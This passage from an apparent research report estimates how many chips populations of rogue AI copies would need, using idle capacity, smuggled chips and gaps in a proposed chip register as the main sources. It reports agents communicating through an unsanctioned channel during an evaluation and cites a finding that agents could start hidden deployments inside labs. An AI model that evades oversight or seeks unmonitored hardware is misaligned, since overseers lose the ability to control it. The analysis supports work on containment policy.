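The first three rows assume that all the arithmetic and all the memory traffic grow by the same factor. This may overstate the computing power needed at 128,000 tokens, where attention accounts for most of the arithmetic, because a model can have ten times as many weights without needing ten times as much arithmetic for attention. In the last row, the weights nearly fill the larger machines. If each copy's cache still took 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, the 32 chips would have room for at most 13 copies and the 64 chips for at most 26, so an operator would need another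 server to run more.

Agents that reuse their caches need less hardware than the third row suggests. If a large open model needs 0.05 H100e per agent on Blackwell chips, a closed model that needs 5 to 10 times as much would take 0.25 to 0.5 H100e, or up to 2.5 by Li and Bye's figures. On H100s, 0.25 to 0.5 would become roughly 2.5 to 5. Karnofsky's estimate of a twentieth of an H100 is therefore about right for an open model on Blackwell chips, and the forum estimate of four H100e would fit a demanding closed model on H100s.

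## What share of the stock a population of copies would take

Nobody has established how many copies of a rogue AI would be enough to matter. The number depends on what the copies were trying to do and how well people resisted them. So the best option is to calculate the share of the stock needed for a few population sizes that are already meaningful.

### Three populations

The smallest population has a precedent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned channel during an OpenAI evaluation from 7 to 13 July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, arrived at the number. It covers the whole week, so fewer agents may have been running at once.

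A second reference point is the research staff of a large AI developer. That is a natural minimum if rogue AIs have to keep pace with the labs, as one commenter on Segerie's post argued. Developers rarely publish a headcount for research alone, so the figure of 5,000 used here is an assumption that could be wrong by a factor of two or three. This population is closer to the first in hours worked than in headcount, because copies can run nonstop. At that pace, 1,200 copies work about 200,000 hours a week, as many as 5,000 employees on 40-hour weeks.

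The third population is a million copies, the number in the forum calculation about *AI 2027* and the low end of Amodei's "millions of instances". Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, so a million copies would equal 1% of that workforce by headcount and about 4% by hours.

### Tokens are not workers

A copy running continuously at 35 tokens per second produces about 3 million tokens a day. For comparison, Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both what the models read and what they wrote. If the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, they wrote about 1 million tokens a day per employee.

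One copy therefore writes as much as AI tools write for three Meta employees. Fewer than 30,000 copies could write as much as those tools do for the whole company. If they ran on Kimi K2.6, they would need about 1,300 H100e. A million copies would write as much as the AI tools of 35 companies like Meta.

Meta's employees also think, meet and write for themselves, so their token use measures how much help they get, not how much they accomplish. A copy that matches the token use of three employees therefore does not necessarily do the work of three people. The figure of 1 million tokens a day per employee also depends heavily on the ratio of tokens read to tokens written. With eight tokens read for each one written, it rises to 2.6 million. The median request in the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and at that ratio each employee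 received only about 110,000 tokens a day. Across these ratios, one copy would match the use of anywhere from one to 27 employees.

Token use can also change much faster than the amount of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month. A researcher who doubles their token use in a month does not start doing the work of two researchers. Prices also distort the comparison. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which by Epoch AI's estimate buys 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That would cover the daily output of fewer than two copies at Opus's price, or more than eight at Kimi's.

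Li and Bye compare hours instead, noting that agents work faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. Hours are the safer unit, but they still don't account for differences in the value of an hour's work. A population of copies is best understood as a quantity of running software, whose value as labor depends on the model and the task.

### Shares of the world's chips

The next table gives each population's share of the delivered stock. All the shares are new calculations based on the estimated hardware per copy for Kimi K2.6, for a model ten times heavier, and for a machine that runs only one copy.

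| How the copies run | H100e per copy | 1,200 copies, end of 2025 | 5,000 copies, end of 2025 | 1 million copies, end of 2025 | 1 million copies, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens of input | 0.014 | 0.00008% | 0.0004% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000 tokens | 0.047 | 0.0003% | 0.001% | 0.23% | 0.09% |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens | 0.56 | 0.003% | 0.014% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
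| Ten times heavier, 128,000 tokens | 5.6 | 0.03% | 0.14% | 28% | 11% |
| One copy per machine of eight H100s | 8 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 40% | 16% |

The stock at the end of 2025 was 20 million H100e. For the end of 2026 the table uses 50 million, which assumes that sales have kept growing 2.5 times a year, the rate Juniewicz and You found. The table also assumes that each copy still needs as much hardware as estimated for Kimi K2.6, and that no chips have broken or been retired. Both totals count delivered chips. If about 40 million H100e are running at the end of 2026, the copies' share of running chips would be a quarter higher than the last column shows.

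The two smaller populations would take a tiny share of the stock whatever the assumptions. Even if 5,000 copies each occupied a whole machine, they would take one chip in 500. At the longest context, 1,200 copies would take about one in 30,000.

The share of the stock that a million copies would take depends on how they run. The row for Kimi K2.6 at 128,000 tokens probably gives the best single estimate, 0.56 H100e per copy, because this is close to the upper end of the range of 0.25 to 0.5 for an agent that runs a top closed model and reuses its cache. At Li and Bye's higher figure of 2.5 H100e per copy, a million copies would take 12.5% of the stock at the end of 2025.

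The two bottom rows would need most or more than all of the supply of the chips they assume. The million copies of the heavier model would need 5.6 million H100e of Blackwell chips, which is 28% of the world's stock but 70% of the roughly 8 million H100e of GB200s and GB300s that existed. The last row assumes a million servers with eight H100s each, or twice as many chips as all the Hoppers Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. No such population could have existed on H100s, but the 40% is still useful as a warning about what happens without batching.

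A population on Blackwell chips would also take a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than its share of H100e suggests. The H100 runs a tenth as many agents per H100e as Blackwell chips do. If every other non-Blackwell chip did the same, the 12 million H100e that aren't Blackwells would add only 15% to what the Blackwells could run. A million copies of Kimi K2.6 at 128,000 tokens would then take about 6% of the world's capacity to run agents, compared with 2.8% of its H100e. The true figure is probably between 2.8% and 6%, since Google's newer TPUs are likely to do better than H100s.

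We can also check the estimates that started the debate against these shares. A copy that needs 0.56 H100e would take one part in 36 million of the stock at the end of 2025, and one that needs 5.6 H100e would take one part in 3.6 million. The forum commenter's figure of one part in 7 million, quoted partly from memory, falls between them. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would have needed 21% of the stock if they ran on Kimi K2.6 with short inputs, but more than eight times the stock with 128,000 tokens each. The stock is therefore large enough for thousands of copies, but it would seriously limit hundreds of millions doing long, demanding work.

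### Compared with one developer's chips

Wijk and others expect lawful users to run far more copies than any rogue population. We can test this against OpenAI's computing power, which was 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. Half of the total, 870,000 H100e, could run 1.55 million copies at 0.56 H100e each.

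| Rogue copies | H100e needed | Share of OpenAI's computing power | OpenAI copies serving users, per rogue copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 670 | 0.04% | 1,300 |
| 5,000 | 2,800 | 0.16% | 310 |
| 1 million | 560,000 | 32% | 1.6 |

The claim holds easily for thousands of rogue copies, even against one company. For a million it barely holds, and changing one assumption can reverse it. Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the world's AI computing power would serve paying users, because they wanted a conservative estimate of revenue. At that share, OpenAI would have run about 620,000 copies for its users, fewer than the million rogue ones. Compared with all five leading developers, which together used 6.1 million H100e, the rogue population would be clearly smaller.

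A million rogue copies is less plausible if the model needs more computing power per copy. At 5.6 H100e per copy, half of OpenAI's computing power would run only 155,000 copies. A million rogue copies would outnumber those by more than six to one, but they would need more than three times as much hardware as OpenAI used in total. An AI with that much hardware would no longer be running on leftover chips. Even at 0.56 H100e per copy, a million copies would need about 90% as much computing power as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

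Comparing hardware is more informative than comparing copies. If both sides run the same model on the same kind of chip with equally good batching, the ratio of copies equals the ratio of hardware. A rogue population on older chips, or in groups too small to batch well, would get fewer copies from each H100e. For example, 2,800 H100e of Blackwells could run 5,000 copies doing agentic work, but 2,800 H100e of H100s would run only about 500, because each copy needs about ten times as many H100e on H100s.

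Token use gives a separate estimate of the lawful population. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second in early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of those were output. At 35 tokens per second per copy, that is the output of nearly 4 million copies. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens per second. That is equivalent to 16 million copies if there are eight input tokens for each output token, or 5.5 million if there are 25. There would then be between 5 and 16 lawful copies for each of a million rogue ones. However, many of the lawful copies were smaller models than Kimi K2.6, and much of Google's output was short summaries of search results.

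Lawful developers' lead over a rogue population should grow as long as that population stays the same size. The number of tokens processed by all providers has been growing about tenfold a year, although the chips can't support that pace for long. OpenAI was on course for at least 5.2 million H100e by the end of 2026, so the hardware for a million copies would fall from 32% of its computing power to 11%. Other developers are growing quickly too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

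Lawful copies would outnumber a small rogue population outside the labs, but only a small fraction of them would actually oppose it. Most write code, answer questions or summarize pages for their users. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's 1.55 million copies worked on security, that would be about 1,550 copies, not many more than the 1,200 in the smallest rogue population. People could move many more copies to security work in an emergency, if they noticed the problem and agreed on what to do. The 1,200 agents in July were also running on a developer's chips, so the same copies could have been counted on either side of the comparison.

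### An unchanged model on newer chips

A population of a given size takes a smaller share of the stock every year if the model stays the same. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6, by Li's estimate, while 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. A population that took 2.8% of the agent capacity at the start of that year would have taken 0.6% at the end. Growth in 8-bit computing power alone would have reduced the share to 1.1%.

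The last column of the table of shares counts only the growth in 8-bit computing power because its hardware figures already assume Blackwell chips. Much of the growth in agent capacity probably came from Blackwells becoming a larger part of the stock. That change would benefit a rogue population that ran on a typical mix of the world's chips, but not one that already ran on Blackwells.

Agent capacity probably can't keep growing 4.6 times a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected growth of 3.4 times a year for a model of fixed size and context length. Memory bandwidth was growing 4.1 times a year and arithmetic 3.4 times, and whichever grows more slowly will eventually limit how many copies the chips can run. If arithmetic is now growing only 2.5 times a year, as recent chip sales suggest, agent capacity may grow at closer to that rate in the long run. Even then, the share of the stock needed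 to run a given number of copies of an unchanged model would fall by more than half every year.

### The same ability from a smaller model

Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing power, by training smaller models that match older, larger ones and by writing software that wastes less of each chip's capacity. This progress, called algorithmic efficiency, means that a rogue AI of a given ability could need far fewer chips next year than now, even if the chips themselves don't improve.

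Researchers can't directly observe the hardware behind closed models, so they use prices as a proxy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) matches models' scores on science, mathematics and programming tests with old price lists from the Internet Archive. It estimates by regression that the price of reaching a given score falls exponentially over time.

Estimates of the speed of that decline differ widely. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall, using a quality-adjusted price index built from about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and the models' benchmark scores. Over 2025 and 2026 the index fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means the price of a given quality roughly halved each year.

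Zhu's figure covers the whole market, including buyers who don't switch to the cheapest adequate model, which may explain part of the gap. It also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year. Depending on the direction, that would change the yearly factor of 2.1 to about 1.3 or 3.4. At 1.3, algorithmic progress would reduce hardware needs only a little.

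The price of an answer also includes profit and the changing cost of chips, so it can fall faster or slower than the amount of hardware needed. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If sellers passed that saving on, a price drop by a factor of 2.1 would mean that the hardware needed per answer fell by a factor of only about 1.6. But strong demand raised the price of renting chips by about 30% in early 2026, and under those conditions the same price drop would mean that the hardware needed fell by a factor of 2.7. A reasonable middle estimate is that the hardware needed per answer halves every year.

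With that assumption, the share of the stock taken by a million copies as able as Kimi K2.6 shrinks quickly. They need 560,000 H100e at the end of 2026, or 1.1% of a stock of 50 million. If hardware per copy halves each year and the stock grows 2.5 times, the share falls fivefold a year, to 0.22% at the end of 2027 and 0.045% at the end of 2028. Dean projects a stock of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 125 million, which would make that year's share 0.28%. The slowest price fall in Epoch AI's range is ninefold a year. If hardware needs fell that fast, the copies would take about 0.05% of the 125 million at the end of 2027.

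### The best model of each year

A rogue AI may also be the newest model of its time, and the computing power needed to run the newest models is not falling. Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell. For a buyer who always moves to the latest model, the efficiency gains went into longer reasoning instead of lower prices.

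Models and contexts are growing too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many weights as K2.6. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A common rule of thumb is that the number of weights should grow with the square root of training computing power, which would make frontier models about 2.2 times larger each year. Quilici and colleagues say that long tasks with many steps now dominate the work of commercial AI servers, and their benchmark allows contexts of up to a million tokens.

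How much more computing power a longer context needs depends on the model's design. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long four closed models took to start answering as the input grew. For two versions of GPT-5.6, the wait grew with the square of the input's length, so twice the text took up to four times as long. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it grew almost in proportion to the length. If the waiting time reflects the amount of computation, some developers have already found a way to avoid the steep growth in attention computation that makes Kimi K2.6 need so much computing power at 128,000 tokens.

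A projection for the frontier needs an assumption about each of these trends. Suppose the weights grow 2.2 times a year, contexts double at proportional cost, and better chips run 1.8 times as many agents per H100e each year, as they did in the year Li measured. Hardware per copy then grows by a factor of

2.2 × 2 / 1.8 ≈ 2.4

a year. The stock grows by almost the same factor, so the share hardly changes. The table puts this projection beside the one for a fixed ability.

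| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock (million H100e) | 50 | 125 | 310 |
| H100e per copy, ability of Kimi K2.6 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Share for a million copies | 1.1% | 0.22% | 0.045% |
| H100e per copy, frontier model | 5.6 | 14 | 33 |
| Share for a million copies | 11% | 11% | 11% |

The frontier row is much less certain than the other row. If contexts stopped growing, the share would fall by about half each year. If contexts doubled and needed four times the computing power, the share would roughly double, to more than 20% at the end of 2027. It would also reach about 20% if chips stopped improving in the number of agents they can run per H100e, which could happen once Blackwells have replaced most older chips. The starting figure of 5.6 H100e per copy is on the high side for an agent that reuses its cache. At 0.5 H100e per copy, the share would stay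 level at 1%.

The fixed-ability rows are relevant to the danger that an AI could survive and do damage at a particular level of ability, because that level requires less and less computing power. If the concern is a contest with lawful AI systems, the frontier projection is more relevant, since a rogue model that stays the same will face better opponents each year.

A rogue AI that kept a constant hundred-thousandth of the world's AI chips would have 500 H100e at the end of 2026, enough to run about 900 copies with the ability of Kimi K2.6. The same share could run about 4,500 such copies a year later and 22,000 at the end of 2028. If the AI instead switched to the heaviest frontier model each year, it could run only about 90 copies throughout.

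## How much of the stock controls could reach

A million copies of Kimi K2.6 would need about 1.1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026, but almost all AI chips are already owned and in use. If a rogue AI could use only one chip in fifty, a million copies would need more than half of the chips available to it. So it matters how many chips are idle and how many are missing from the records governments would rely on. There is little public evidence on either number, but enough for rough estimates.

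### Spare capacity

Epoch AI estimated the demand for AI output by starting from software engineers, who use AI most heavily. There are about 30 million worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which makes about 14 million daily users. If each used 1 million output tokens a day, as the average Meta employee does, they would need about 160 million tokens per second. If each used 25 million a day, which is how many $300 buys from Kimi K2.6, they would need about 4 billion per second. Epoch AI rounds the range to between 200 million and 4 billion.

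At the context length typical of coding agents, estimated demand is between 3% and 67% of what the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the high estimate is eight times that output.

Demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. The time until demand catches up, in years, is

ln(supply / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4)

By this calculation, the wait for coding agents is less than five months using the high estimate of demand and a little over three years using the low one. If supply instead grows 4.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity for agentic work recently did, the wait is between six months and four and a half years.

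Subtracting demand from supply would not give the number of idle chips. The demand estimate covers one profession and assumes that all its daily AI users use AI the way staff at two rich companies do, while the supply estimate leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also doesn't know the size of the models behind today's demand.

Chip rental prices, which rose by about 30% in early 2026, are more direct evidence. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Every type of chip offered for rent without a long contract had sold out.

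The shortage is mostly of new chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although some of the rise may come from changes in which chips the providers listed. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. That group seems to be chips released before 2020, which Epoch AI's count of the stock leaves out.

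High rents imply that few chips lack a paying customer, but some rented chips may sit idle, because a customer with a one-year contract pays whether or not the chip runs. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand chips would not give them back even after prices rose, so a shortage may encourage people to hold chips they don't yet need. Use also varies over the day. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times, which suggests it has spare capacity off-peak.

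Data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. The share of chips that are idle is probably smaller than the unused 20–40%, since a busy chip can also draw less than its maximum power. If 5% of the roughly 40 million H100e running at the end of 2026 are idle at any moment, the idle chips amount to 2 million H100e. A million copies of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts would need 28% of that, and 5,000 copies would need 0.14%. The idle hours are scattered among many owners, so no group of copies could count on using all of them, but a chip shortage that raises rental prices would hardly constrain a few thousand copies.

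### What public surveys can locate

Outside authorities can control a chip more easily if they know where it is. The best public survey is Epoch AI's database of large data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that in September 2026 the database covered 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the coverage at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

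Researchers at Epoch AI find the sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They estimate each site's electrical power from the number and size of its cooling units, and its computing power from the chips its owner was buying at the time. The electrical power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

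The 46% coverage figure is consistent with the rest of Epoch AI's data. The database has grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. A megawatt supports about 1,200 H100e of Blackwell chips, so the sites could hold up to 19 million H100e. That is close to 46% of the 40 million running chips, which is about 18 million.

That leaves around 22 million H100e missing from the survey. Much of this probably belongs to the five hyperscalers. If they still own 71% of the stock, their missing chips make up at least 25% of it, even if they own every chip at the 99 sites. Some of the missing chips may be in older buildings, because the survey mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Chips delivered before then come to only 1.6 million H100e, but owners can install new chips in old buildings. Amazon's standard buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of Trainium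 chips, are also hard to assess from above because they have no visible cooling fans.

Sites under 100 megawatts make up another part of the remainder. They are small by current standards, but a 100-megawatt site full of Blackwells would have about 120,000 H100e, enough to run more than 200,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts.

Coverage is worst outside the United States. Only three of the 86 sites in the September survey were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, so it could account for up to 4 million of the missing 22 million H100e.

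Even when researchers can't find a chip from satellite images, the company that sold it, the utility that powers it and the government that taxes its owner may know about it. Epoch AI's world total comes largely from sales, so nearly all the chips researchers can't find have appeared in some maker's accounts. Makers sometimes check on chips after delivery. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff.

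Even when a chip's first buyer is known, its current location may not be. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia took inventory at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 amount to roughly 111,000 H100e, more than half a percent of the world's stock at the time. Nobody has publicly proved where they went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none were smuggled.

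### Chips outside official records

Trade statistics show a larger discrepancy. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though such records can also differ for innocent reasons.

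The number of chips this represents depends on the price. In the largest US smuggling indictment, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI estimates that these contained 141,000 H100e, which works out to about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, $3.2 billion buys about 180,000 H100e, or 0.9% of the 20 million that chipmakers had delivered by the end of 2025. If the servers contained only H100s, at $25,000 each, the figure falls to 128,000. If the declared values also included a reseller's markup of 100%, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would fall to 64,000, or 0.3% of the stock.

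Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips since 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one seizure in October. At the Supermicro price, the shipment contained about 690 H100e, which is less than half a percent of the trade gap. Those chips could still run about 1,200 copies of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts, as many as there were agents in the July incident at OpenAI.

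Estimates of all smuggling to China are higher than the Malaysian figure and very uncertain. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Many were older A100s, so Epoch AI converts the estimate to about 103,000 H100e, or 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025, to a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e.

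Epoch AI's own median, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, has a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Court cases and press investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts this for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scales the result up, assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light. The median is 530,000.
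- **Chips on sale in China.** Following CNAS, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median is 700,000.

The agreement is reassuring, but both calculations depend on guesses about what investigators didn't see. The assumed share of diverted chips that are detected ranges from 10% to 80%. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, warns that its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because they cover six months of records and count only chips named in the documents. The Malaysian trade gap can't be added to Epoch AI's total, because both may include many of the same chips.

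The median estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips would be enough to run about 1.2 million copies of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts. But a rogue AI could not simply take these chips. Their owners often paid well above the usual price, and selling them is legal within China, so Chinese authorities could probably find many of them if they wanted to. The smuggling figures are more useful as a measure of how much an effort to contain a rogue AI might leak. US rules that governments and companies took seriously let through about 3% of the world's stock in roughly three years. If controls against a rogue AI leaked at the same rate, it would still have enough chips to run a million copies.

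### A register of chip clusters

Export rules govern where a chip may go, but officials know little about what happens to it afterwards. A register would track each chip throughout its working life. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as part of a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

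Governments would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more than 16 H100e of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. They would have to give each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be exempt because they reach both limits without exceeding either.

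The table compares the threshold with the hardware that holds the weights of one large model at 4 bits each.

| Model | Size of weights (gigabytes) | H100s needed, in servers of eight | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 500 | 8 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 16 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 | 24 | Yes |
| Closed model five times the size of Kimi K2.6 | 2,500 | 32 | Yes |

Controls on machines that can run the largest models depend mostly on the memory limit. Six GB300s count as about 15 H100e, below the limit on computing power, but their 1,700 gigabytes of memory could hold Kimi K3. Any machine that holds Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits exceeds the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, whatever chips it uses. This may not last, because a model of the same ability would fit under the limit if it were only about 9% smaller.

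The proposal's threshold is meant to make large training runs impractical on undeclared chips, not to stop a rogue AI from running a finished model. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the treaty would require monitoring, and about two years to reach 10^24, where it would prohibit training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. They suggest that the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100e. Even that threshold would exempt a server of eight H100s running Kimi K2.6, unless the memory limit also fell below 640 gigabytes.

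The main argument for a register is that ownership is concentrated, so agreements with the five hyperscalers would cover most of the stock. Large sites are also hard to conceal. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them.

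The number of inspections looks manageable for the largest data centers. Fewer than 100 data centers hold nearly half of the world's AI computing power, while the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. The number of sites holding the other 22 million H100e is unknown. There would be about 220 if they average 100,000 H100e each, but 22,000 if they average 1,000, in which case inspectors would need a lot of help from national governments.

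Even a complete register of AI chips would not record what the chips were running. METR concluded that AI agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments inside the companies that developed them, but could not have hidden a significant one from an active company investigation. Vermes also reports this limit in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

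### What partial coverage leaves out

The main objection to relying on a register is that even if it misses only a small share of chips, those chips can still run many copies of an AI. The next table applies different levels of coverage to the 50 million H100e that makers will have delivered by the end of 2026, assuming contexts of 128,000 tokens.

| Share of the stock covered | H100e left out | Copies of Kimi K2.6 | Copies of a model ten times heavier |
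|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 million | 8.9 million | 890,000 |
| 99% | 500,000 | 890,000 | 89,000 |
| 99.9% | 50,000 | 89,000 | 8,900 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 | 8,900 | 890 |

Controls would have to cover about 98.9% of the stock to leave too few chips for a million copies of Kimi K2.6, and 99.994% to leave too few for 5,000 copies. No chip control has come close to 99.994%. The last column applies only to large clusters that escape registration. Clusters left out because they are below MIRI's threshold could run Kimi K2.6 but could not hold the heavier model's weights.

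These are upper limits, because the uncovered chips already have owners and users. If coverage were 99% and a rogue AI could use 1% of the uncovered chips, it would have 5,000 H100e. Running 5,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 would take 56% of those chips, though only 0.006% of the world's stock. Running a million copies would take more than a hundred times as many chips as the AI could use. Controls might therefore prevent a large population of copies even if they could never rule out a small one.

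As the total stock grows, a fixed number of unmonitored chips makes up a smaller share of it, but the risk falls by less than that share does. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. If 500,000 H100e stayed off the register, they would fall from 1% of the stock at the end of 2026 to about 0.16% two years later, at current growth rates. They could still run as many copies as before, or four times as many if the hardware needed for a given ability halved each year. Chips last only about three to six years, so the unregistered stock would eventually wear out if no new chips leaked into it.
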